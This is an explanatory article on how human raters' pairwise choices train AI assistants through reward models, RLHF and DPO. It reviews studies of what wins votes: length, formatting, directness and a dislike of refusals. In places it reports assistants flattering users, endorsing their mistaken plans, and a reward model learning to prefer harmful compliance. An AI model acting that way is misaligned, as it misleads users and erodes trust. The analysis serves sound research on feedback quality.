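# Which response qualities human raters reward: clarity, caution, brevity and warmth

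## What raters do and how their choices train a model

Companies build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. They first train a language model on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage but can't reliably answer a question. Later stages turn the model into an assistant. In one of these, people compare two responses to the same prompt (the message a user sends) and pick the better one, and the company then adjusts the model to produce more responses like the ones they chose. The qualities these people tend to pick, for good reasons or bad, therefore shape how the assistant answers everyone else.

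A rater is anyone who makes such a choice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical version of the task from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. A paid worker typed a message asking for help, saw two responses, and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. The conversation continued from that response, and the worker chose again at the next turn. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Each remaining judgement became a preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the worker chose, but not why.

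### One question, four replies

The missing reason matters because two responses seldom differ in only one respect. Suppose a user wants to open a coffee stall, expects to sell 400 cups a month at £3 each, will pay £1,500 a month in rent, and asks whether the plan is good. On these figures it isn't. Sales come to £1,200, which is £300 less than the rent before the owner has bought a single coffee bean. An assistant might give any of these replies:

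| Reply | Strong on | Weak on | Mentions that sales fall below the rent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, good plan. Do three things in order: get a street-trading licence, buy a second-hand machine, and open by 7 a.m. for the commuters." | Clarity | Accuracy | No |
| "It may depend on a number of factors. Takings of roughly £1,200 could potentially fall short of rent of £1,500, though sales are hard to predict, so you might wish to consult an accountant." | Caution | Clarity | Yes, hedged |
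| "No. £1,200 in sales won't cover £1,500 in rent." | Brevity | Warmth | Yes |
| "What a lovely idea! You've clearly put your heart into this, and customers will taste it in every cup. Go for it!" | Warmth | Accuracy | No |

Clarity is how easily the intended reader can understand a response. The licence-and-machine reply is clear but wrong. Caution is wording that signals uncertainty, limits or risk, including hedges ("may", "could"), caveats and admissions of not knowing. Some caution about the sales forecast is fair, but the cautious reply also hedges a subtraction, and a hurried reader could miss the fact that settles the question. Brevity means using no more words than the reader's purpose needs. Nine words are enough to answer the question as asked, but a user who wants to rescue the plan needs a few more (500 cups would pay only the rent).

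Warmth is a friendly, caring tone, whatever the response says about the user's claims. The warm reply could have kept its kind opening and then pointed out the missing £300 instead of endorsing the plan. Accuracy is whether the response is true and includes any fact that would change the answer, and only the cautious and brief replies come close to meeting that standard.

The warm reply and the brief one differ in tone, length and correctness. A rater may pick the warm reply because it is kind, but the data would look the same if the rater had preferred it for being longer or for ignoring the rent.

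### Who the raters are

Much of the published work relies on paid workers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what a stranger had wanted. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, the workers wrote their own prompts, but Bai and colleagues found that the workers' choices matched those of the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Companies can also steer paid workers with written guidelines. A paid worker reading about the coffee stall has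 no money at stake and may have no strong reason to do the sum.

Public voters do the task for free. On Arena, a website that ranks AI models, a visitor enters a prompt and reads responses from two unnamed models. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and its official rankings exclude votes cast after that, according to Arena's *FAQ*. When companies test unreleased models on the site, Arena gives them conversation data to help improve those models, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, where users can continue both conversations for several turns before voting.

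Users also judge their own conversations, usually with one response on the screen rather than two. The signal may be a thumbs-up, a heart, or carrying on with the conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions in a chat product as a yes-or-no signal because hearts are plentiful enough at scale, easy to interpret, and correlated with longer-term measures such as whether users come back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update added ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training signal. Users know better than anyone what they meant by a question, but someone asking about their own plan for a coffee stall also hopes it will work.

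Companies can mix these sources. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Choices by trained annotators were the main signal, because user behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The team tried predicting several user reactions but kept only two, a thumbs-up and a further message within ten minutes, and used them only to select training examples.

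### From choices to behaviour

A company cannot ask a person about every response a model might write. It therefore trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, its prediction of how highly raters would score that response. Raters never supply such numbers, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

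P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%. With a gap of 0.20, e^−0.20 is 0.819, and 1 divided by 1.819 is 0.55, so raters choose A 55% of the time. A gap of 0.62 gives 65%, and it takes a gap of 2 to reach 88%. Only the gap counts: scores of 7.62 and 7.00 predict exactly the same choices as 0.62 and 0.

The formula also determines how disagreement among raters affects the scores. If 65 raters in 100 would choose the warm coffee-stall reply over the brief one, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 0.62 in favour of the warm reply. The other 35, who noticed the rent or just disliked the gushing, only make the gap somewhat smaller.

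Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair, the training program calculates the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model scored the chosen response 0.62 above the other, the probability is 65% and the penalty is 0.43, while a score 0.62 below the other gives a probability of 35% and a penalty of 1.05. Ouyang and colleagues got more pairs from each prompt by having contractors rank four to nine responses at once, since a ranking of four contains six pairs. When they held back one group of contractors at a time, their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the held-back contractors, which is not far from the rate at which the contractors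 agreed with one another.

Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The assistant model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts with no person reading the results. To stop the assistant from drifting towards odd text that happens to score well, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

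reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

If training makes a response ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty subtracts 2.3 × β from its reward, where β is a number the developers choose. The penalty slows the model's drift but doesn't stop it, and a slight preference among raters can still grow into a strong habit. The reward can also come from more than one source. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things its reward signals are meant to capture, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

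Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains an assistant on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the assistant itself. Each response's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since training began. If β is 0.1, the chosen response is now 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected one has not changed, then the logarithm of 7.4 is 2.0, the gap between the scores is 0.20, and the formula gives the rater's choice a probability of 55%. Training then widens the gap. A company can also use DPO and RLHF one after the other, and Nie and colleagues used both. Both methods learn from labels that record which response the rater chose but not the reason.

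### Measuring the effect of one quality

Researchers who want to know why have three main tools, and they support different conclusions.

The cheapest is regression on choices that already exist. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven preference datasets. They used software to find recurring differences between paired responses, such as one of them using emojis, and then fitted, for each such feature,

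P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference)

As in the Bradley–Terry formula, σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The program estimates α, β and γ from the data. (This β is unrelated to the penalty above.) Including length stops a feature from getting credit merely because it turns up in longer responses. The result is easiest to read as a win-rate change, which is how many percentage points more or less often a response is chosen when it has the feature. If responses with emojis won 55% of the time and otherwise similar ones without them won 50%, the win-rate change would be +5 points.

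Rankings of models need a further adjustment, because a model may win votes through its layout as well as its content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran Arena under its earlier name, Chatbot Arena, introduced style control for this:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of model A − strength of model B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Each Δ is a measured difference in style between the two responses, and each γ is the weight estimated for it from the votes. LMSYS used length and counts of headings, bold text and lists. It divided each difference by the total for the two responses, so that a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for much less between responses of 500 and 520 tokens than between responses of 20 and 40. It then put the differences on a common scale. Length received a weight of 0.249, so between two equally strong models, a response one standard deviation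 longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time.

That doesn't measure how much voters like length itself, because good explanations are often long and voters may be choosing the explanation. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better, and calls its own analysis "still observational". It is also hard to separate the effects of features that often appear together. The weight on lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the formula and 0.031 when it included length. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, had the same problem with about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA. Bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when they tested it alone, and 19% higher odds once they also accounted for headings, lists, emojis and code blocks. A 19% rise in odds takes an even contest to about a 54% chance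 of winning. They also warn that a formula that controls for length can remove real quality along with the padding.

Since March 2026, Arena has turned one in ten of its ordinary one-model chats into a comparison. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes are biased towards the response on the left and towards models from the same company as the model the user had already been talking to. Arena has added a further term to its formula for each bias, but the formula can't adjust for biases that nobody has measured.

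Counterfactual pairs avoid much of this. Researchers rewrite one response so that a single quality changes, then ask raters to choose between the two versions. For the coffee stall, both replies would include "£1,200 in sales won't cover £1,500 in rent", but only one would have a friendly tone. If raters favour the friendlier version, accuracy can't be the explanation.

Rewriting a response to change one quality tends to change other things too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each response to exaggerate one quality, then rewrite that version to undo the exaggeration. They compared these two versions with each other, rather than using the original, so that both carried the marks of machine rewriting. For each quality, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. With 100 pairs, a result near 50% could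 be off by about ten points in either direction.

Of the three tools, only counterfactual pairs can show that a quality causes raters to choose a response, and only to the extent that the rewriting changed nothing else. Regression and style control show which qualities are correlated with winning. These correlations still help predict what training will do because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause raters' choices. If raters reward careful answers and careful answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score long answers highly.

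## Which qualities predict the chosen response

To find out what raters reward, researchers label many qualities in each response and check which ones predict the raters' choices. The results depend a good deal on who the raters were, what they had asked about, and who or what labelled the responses.

### Twenty-nine properties on Chatbot Arena

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, made an early attempt with about 5,200 votes from Chatbot Arena. They listed 29 properties that a response might have, such as being friendly, long, well formatted or free of severe errors, and took some of them from an earlier regression in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had looked at agreement with the user. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, labelled nearly all of these properties in both responses, mostly on a scale from 0 to 3. For each property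 the researchers then recorded +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if the two were level, and fitted

P(A chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Each φ is one of those comparisons, and each α is the weight that best fits the votes. Putting a single weight through σ gives the chance that a response wins when it is ahead on that property and level on the other 28. A chance above 50% means voters favoured the property. The Bayesian regression starts by assuming that every weight is close to zero and adjusts each one only as far as the votes require. Li and colleagues fitted it separately for ten kinds of request, such as coding, advice and conversation, and again for unsafe requests. They also had 32 language models choose between the same responses, to compare the models' preferences with the voters'.

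The results for errors, averaged over the kinds of request, were:

| Ahead only in having fewer… | Arena voters | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
| moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo. But GPT-4-Turbo had an unfair advantage because it had also determined what counted as an error, using a reference answer it wrote itself. None of the other models did much better than the voters. The voters had no reference answer, so 62.9% may reflect errors they missed as well as errors they forgave. The figure for minor errors probably means no reaction at all, because such errors were rare (0.23 per response, against 0.59 severe ones) and the method leaves a weight near zero when there is little evidence.

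Voters more clearly disliked responses that admitted limits, where the assistant said it couldn't do something or had made a mistake. Admitting limits was among their three least favoured properties for nine of the eleven groups of requests, all except exam questions and functional writing such as emails. It's hard to know how much of this is a dislike of candour, because an assistant that says it can't look up today's weather has also failed to give the weather, and the labels capture that failure only roughly.

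In the 388 prompts where users revealed an opinion, voters most favoured responses that supported it, while GPT-4-Turbo most favoured responses without severe errors. In another 401 prompts, which contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4-Turbo most favoured responses that corrected it, but correction wasn't among the voters' top three properties. Other preferences depended on the task. Friendliness was in the voters' top three for conversation and in their bottom three for tasks like translating or summarising a text.

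Li and colleagues also tested these findings by instructing four models to write with the voters' three favourite properties for each kind of request, or with the three least favoured. Two of the researchers then compared the results with GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary answers on 80 prompts. The favourite properties raised win rates by 0 to 3.75 percentage points, and the least favoured lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. The evidence is limited, with only 80 prompts and two judges from the research team, but the largest falls suggest that some of the disliked properties do make voters less likely to choose a response.

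### Finding features without a list

A list drawn up in advance can only contain qualities that somebody thought of. Movva and colleagues had software look for the differences first, and brought in the raters' choices only at the end:

1. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives a record of how the two differ, though not one that a person can read.
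2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild that record from a menu of 32 features, using about four of them for any given pair. With so few allowed at once, each feature tends to settle on a single recurring contrast. It takes a positive value if response A has more of the quality and a negative value if B does.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's labels correlate with its values.
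4. A regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the raters' choices while holding the difference in word count constant.

The first three steps don't need votes. They identify what Movva and colleagues call a dataset's measurable preferences, the features that differ within its pairs and that raters could base a choice on. If both replies in every coffee-stall pair mentioned the rent, the votes couldn't show whether raters care about it. The last step uses the votes to identify the dataset's expressed preferences, the features that predict which response raters chose.

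Two of the seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, used the same instruction to ask people to start conversations about their values. PRISM collected responses from 21 different models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with "diverse values", and those differ mostly in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Neither dataset could therefore have measured all the preferences found in the other, regardless of who the raters were.

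Of the remaining datasets, HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of paid workers' choices, the Arena data come from public voters, and the Reddit data compare human-written comments by upvotes. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and Tulu 3 is a mixture compiled for training. The table gives win-rate changes in percentage points for some recurring features. Where Movva and colleagues measured the opposite feature, such as prose instead of lists, the sign is reversed.

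| Feature | More likely to win | Less likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| A direct answer with specific content | PRISM +44, Community Alignment +36, Reddit +8 | none |
| Lists or headings instead of plain prose | Community Alignment +48, Arena +19 | PRISM −5 |
| Uncertainty or a noncommittal reply instead of an answer | none | Arena −21, HH-RLHF −14, PRISM −10 |
| A definite answer or opinion | PKU-SafeRLHF +9, Reddit +8 | PRISM −8 |
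| An informal tone | Reddit +7 | PRISM −9 |
| Refusing a harmful request | PKU-SafeRLHF +34, HH-RLHF +14 | Arena −31 |

The direction of each effect is more informative than its size. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues compared only the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one, which exaggerates every effect, and for Reddit they kept only pairs in which the winner had at least twice as many upvotes. The wording of a feature also varies slightly between datasets. To check whether this caused the reversals, they had a language model apply the same 12 descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. The effects in Reddit and Arena again tended to be the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes, for instance, made a response more likely to be chosen in Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF.

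Raters in all these groups most reliably prefer direct, on-topic answers. Movva and colleagues describe structured formatting as consistently rewarded too, although PRISM is a small exception. This fits what Zilinskas and colleagues found in French votes.

Uncertainty is harder to summarise. PRISM's raters, many of whom were discussing subjects like abortion and religion, marked down responses that gave definite opinions, offered uncertainty in place of an answer, or declined to express any view on a controversial topic (−14). They seem to have wanted a substantive answer that gave more than one side. A rater can dislike "I'm not sure" as a whole reply and still like a careful qualification inside a full one, so a single weight for "hedging" would combine two different reactions.

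Some features are also proxies for other qualities. On Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, even though 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, someone who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event preferred a response about outfits to one about renting clothes to help the planet. These raters were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to mark down sustainability even in reply to a question about it.

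Averages also hide disagreement among raters. On the same dataset, plain prose did 48 points worse than lists overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred prose.

Accuracy hardly appears in any of these lists, but this doesn't show that raters ignore it. Movva and colleagues first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Embeddings also capture what a response is about much better than whether it is true.

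### The votes against refusals

The strongest preference on Arena was against refusing, at −31 points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that the losing response had usually declined a sexual, violent or otherwise harmful request, while the winning one had complied. A related feature, leaving out sexual roleplay or description, had an effect of −14 points, which was just as large after they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. This means that in some cases voters wanted the content itself and weren't only annoyed at being refused.

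Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the Arena data to find out what a model learns from such votes, then tested it on RewardBench 2. It picked the safe response 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to prefer the harmful ones. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while accuracy on the rest of the test, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

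The same swap changed Arena's ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even contest into one it would win about 66% of the time, and 16 of the 30 models moved by 50 points or more. So a fairly small set of votes on one kind of request can greatly affect both training and rankings. But swapping the labels overrules the people who voted, and a developer has to justify that on grounds other than the data.

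### Reasons supplied afterwards

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer why voters preferred one response over another in 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes, rather than measuring features of the responses. GPT-4o was given both responses and the voter's choice, and it suggested likely reasons for that choice. It produced 4,469 differently worded reasons, then merged similar ones into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data, which together cover more than 89% of the original reasons. Most votes had two reasons. Clarity came up for 48% of the votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29%, and conciseness and relevance for 15% each.

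That vocabulary is useful, but the percentages measure how often GPT-4o gave each reason, not how much each quality helps a response win. GPT-4o was told which response had won, and it could nearly always find something clear about that response, though the loser may have been just as clear. A check with 50 people had the same weakness, because they also knew which response had won. When they picked the best explanation from six options, they chose GPT-4o's more than 70% of the time.

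Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) describes a harder test. Prolific, which recruits research participants, had a model explain raters' choices and turned its explanations into features, such as citing named sources or committing to a recommendation. It then scored the conversations for those features again with the raters' choices hidden. Adding the new scores made predictions of those choices 1.4 points worse. The explanations had sounded convincing mainly because the model had been given the result.

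The 21 categories do capture real differences between chosen and rejected responses, however, at least for a quality as easy to see as length. When Vodrahalli and colleagues used DPO to train two small models on the pairs that GPT-4o had labelled "concise", the models' responses became 60% shorter.

### Reasoning and nuance in PRISM

PRISM has an advantage over most preference datasets because its participants also scored every response. In late 2023, about 1,400 people in 35 countries wrote opening prompts, read replies from up to four models, and rated each reply from 1 to 100. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran these replies through the Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely an online comment is to show qualities such as reasoning, nuance, compassion and toxicity. They tested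 which of these qualities predicted the top-rated reply.

Reasoning and nuance predicted the chosen response much better than the other qualities did. The two were so closely correlated (about 0.9) that the researchers multiplied them into a single measure. Its coefficient was 1.036, so a rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds of getting the top score by e^0.1036, an increase of about 11%. The same calculation gives 16% for conversations about controversial subjects. (The paper reports 18% instead of 11% because it divides the effect of a one-point rise by ten, which overstates the effect of a 0.1 rise because the curve gets steeper.) Telling a personal story lowered the odds by about 4%. Compassion made no clear difference to which reply got the top score, though more compassionate replies tended to score slightly higher.

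More toxic replies and replies that showed curiosity (for instance, by asking the user a question) received lower scores on average but were more likely to be the top choice. This can happen if such replies divide raters, with many giving them very low scores and a few giving them the best score in the conversation. Preference pairs record only which reply won, so a reward model built from them would be trained without the low scores.

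Kyrychenko and colleagues didn't include length in their regression, although explaining reasoning makes a reply longer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the same ratings using 12 features that a program could compute directly from the text, comparing only replies to the same prompt and adjusting for which model wrote them. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Closeness to the subject of the prompt was associated with a score 3.69 points higher, lists or headings with one 1.93 points higher, and phrases of refusal or "as an AI" disclaimers with one 2.14 points lower. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05). Some of the effect that Kyrychenko and colleagues attribute to reasoning may therefore come from length, or from the extra information in longer replies. The replies were short by current standards, with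 a median of 57 words, so there was often room to add more.

PRISM's participants also judged their chosen reply on qualities such as factuality and safety, so Chen and colleagues could check the program's labels against people's impressions. The number of cautionary phrases had practically no relation to how safe people thought a reply was. The density of names and numbers had practically none to how factual it seemed, though longer replies did seem more factual. The near-zero result for caution therefore means that people didn't react to the number of certain phrases. They may still have reacted to caution in another form, or to caution that suited the question.

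### How much of a choice these qualities explain

Several quite different methods now predict about two choices in three, and progress beyond that has been slow.

For comparison, Movva and colleagues trained reward models on the same choices. These models can use anything in the text, including patterns that nobody has named. The researchers compared predictions using AUC. Given one pair that response A won and another that response B won, AUC is how often the predictor gives A a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the named features averaged 0.672 and the reward models 0.766. The named features recovered 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so most of what a reward model learns from Anthropic's data has yet to be described.

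Raters' explanations gave these features some support. On Community Alignment, 60% of raters' written reasons matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Even the reward models failed to predict about a third of choices. On Community Alignment, the largest dataset, a model with 3 billion parameters predicted 68.6% of choices correctly, and one with 8 billion predicted 68.7%. Chen and colleagues got 65.8% on PRISM, and a more flexible method added 1.1 points. Information about each rater helped very little. The most useful kind the team tried, written feedback the rater had given in other conversations, added 0.13 points.

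Prolific found the same limit with much newer models. In its HUMAINE study, people in the UK and US talk to two unnamed models about a subject of their own and then pick the better one. From about 50,000 clear choices among 51 models, the company built predictors using length, structure, hedging, flattery and a language model's scores for quality. Their accuracy levelled off at about 66%. A language model that read both conversations and predicted the winner directly did about one point better, even when it also saw the rater's past reasoning. Sorting raters into hidden groups with different tastes didn't help.

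In HUMAINE, the quality that best predicted the chosen response was how well it achieved the user's goal, rather than any aspect of style. Responses that a language model judged better on this measure had 49% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation of advantage. Part of this is because better models win more often. Adjusting for model strength reduces the figure to 28%, which would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Showing real engagement with the user had a similar effect (31%). These effects are modest, which is consistent with many small factors influencing the choice.

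Much of the difficulty in predicting choices comes from close contests. According to Prolific, the measured gap in quality is more than twice as large when there is a clear winner, and such cases are easy to predict. When the two responses are about equally good, the choice may depend on whether one of them fitted the user's circumstances, which a list of general features won't capture. Li and colleagues may have reached 78% with their 29 properties because their data contained few close contests. Arena's models in 2023 ranged from very weak to very strong, and the researchers had removed all the ties.

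Nobody knows yet whether personal taste or carelessness explains the third of choices that remain unpredicted. If HUMAINE's raters agreed with each other as often as the InstructGPT contractors did, about 73% of the time, a predictor that always chose the majority's pick would be right at least that often, because following the majority is never worse than copying one rater at random. Disagreement alone then wouldn't explain a limit of 66%. But each HUMAINE participant has a different conversation, so there is no agreement rate to measure. Prolific plans to have the same people repeat the same comparisons, which would show how often they contradict themselves. It also reports that a single overall impression accounts for 65% of the variation in its participants' ratings, and suspects that the closeness to 66% is no coincidence, but it may well be. A share of variation starts at zero and a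 rate of correct guesses between two options starts at 50%, so there's no obvious reason for the two numbers to match.

Which model wrote a response also matters a great deal. In PRISM, the model and the response's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation, and adding all 12 text features raised this to 25.6%. Later in each conversation, participants compared two replies from the same model. Chen and colleagues applied the weights estimated from the opening replies to 17,908 of these pairs and predicted the preferred reply 54.8% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Length still helped, but by 1.84 points instead of 5.56.

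## Clarity and brevity: formatting, detail and length

Length and layout are the easiest qualities of a response to measure, and both repeatedly appear among those that raters reward. Clarity and brevity depend on what the reader can follow and needs, which a count of words or bullet points can't establish. A preference for long, formatted responses therefore doesn't show that raters like clarity or dislike brevity.

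### What resembles clarity

A fluent response can still leave the reader unsure what to do. Tidy formatting can separate facts that belong together. For example, a reply about the coffee stall could list £1,200 under "Revenue" and £1,500 under "Fixed costs" and never compare the two. Simple words can also explain nothing, as in "it depends on a few things". Readers can even feel that they have understood when they haven't. Chen and colleagues cite psychological research in which ease of reading affected people's impression of a message regardless of its substance.

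A vote records that impression. To find out whether voters understood a response, a researcher would have to give them a task that uses it, such as working out how many cups the stall must sell to cover its rent. Arena and Compar:IA don't give voters such tasks.

Organisation seems to affect these impressions more than polish does. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored pairs of answers to questions that need a detailed explanation, then used the differences in score to predict which answer people had preferred. Across 5,074 pairs, coherence (how logically an answer is organised) had a weight of 0.59 and completeness 0.41. Fluency had a weight of only 0.09, and grammar was slightly negative at −0.04. These weights are only roughly comparable, because the scales differed and AI models supplied several of the scores. About 70% of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange,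 where an answer counted as preferred if it got more votes than a rival posted earlier.

However, formatting can help people understand. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of cues such as headings and emphasis in teaching materials, which covered 103 studies and about 12,200 participants. On average, these cues helped people remember and apply the material, and made it feel less demanding. So a voter who favours a well-structured response may be choosing the one that is easier to learn from.

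However, good presentation helps a wrong answer as much as a right one. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, with the answers people had posted there. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% of them verbose. When 12 programmers compared the two kinds of answer, they preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, largely because it was comprehensive and well written, and they overlooked its errors 39% of the time. The error rate is for an early version of ChatGPT and is a poor guide to current models, but it is still relevant that programmers could miss a mistake in a well-presented answer about programming.

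### Formatting and vocabulary in the French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of presentation, analysing 137,293 non-tied votes from Compar:IA involving 116 models. In 11% of these conversations the user carried on after voting, so the researchers reconstructed and measured only the text visible at the time of the vote. They then estimated how much a lead of one standard deviation in each feature changed a response's odds of winning, accounting for which model wrote it.

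| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |
| Readability (French formula) | – | – | −0.8% |

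The last column uses 127,092 votes, because some responses lacked one of the language measures. On those same votes, the figure for bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0% once the formula included length and language, so the drop isn't due to a different sample. The figure for lists fell the most, to a level that chance could explain. As on Arena, much of the apparent preference for lists overlapped with the preference for length.

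Even the larger figures describe a modest advantage, since an 11% rise in odds takes an even contest only to about 53%.

Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in each stretch of 50 tokens, averaged over the response. It is almost unrelated to length, which is why its estimate changed less than most when the researchers altered the formula. Voters may have been responding to less repetition, or to more subject-specific terms and therefore more information. When the researchers left out capitalised words, as a rough way of removing names, the effect was still 13.3%. They avoid calling the measure "richness", and it may well reflect content as much as style.

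The three readability formulas estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. The one designed for French had no detectable relation to the votes, and the two calibrated for English added little. Simple wording in this narrow sense doesn't seem to win votes, though these formulas can't measure how clear an explanation is.

Some apparent preferences for a style are actually preferences for particular models. Longer sentences appeared to raise a response's odds of winning by 23.7%, mostly because voters preferred models that happen to write long sentences. When the researchers accounted for which model wrote each response, the figure fell to 2.3%.

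The value of formatting also depends on the task. Bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds in requests for advice and 34.7% higher odds in summaries, but had no clear benefit in translations (−11.8%, with a wide margin of error). Code blocks helped in answers about code (+13.1%) and hurt in writing tasks (−6.1%). This is roughly the pattern we would expect if voters liked formatting because it was useful. However, the researchers sorted prompts into tasks by keyword, and a third of the prompts fitted no category.

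Another explanation is that voters skim. *What Wins a Vote?* compares votes cast after one message from the user with votes cast after several. In the full formula, the advantage of bold text fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, while that of vocabulary variety hardly changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Bold text is easier to notice at a glance than varied vocabulary, so people may rely on layout until they have more to judge by. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who stop after one message. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the platform, acknowledges that some users may vote based on length, tone or formatting without reading both responses carefully.

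### What an adjusted ranking measures

If presentation wins votes, a model can climb a public ranking without becoming more capable. Arena introduced style control in 2024 partly because people were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked very high, while Claude ranked lower than many users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang report in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that after the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, tying for first place on hard prompts.

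Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found a similar pattern among people using its chat application for their own purposes. During conversations, the application occasionally shows a second, unnamed model's response alongside the usual one. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw figures include the effect of stronger models writing longer responses. When Scale AI adjusted for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. When it adjusted for formatting, OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth.

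Scale AI also found that users favoured responses that took longer to load. The company suspects that users take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. *compar:IA* raises the opposite possibility, that a fast response may seem more fluent or reliable.

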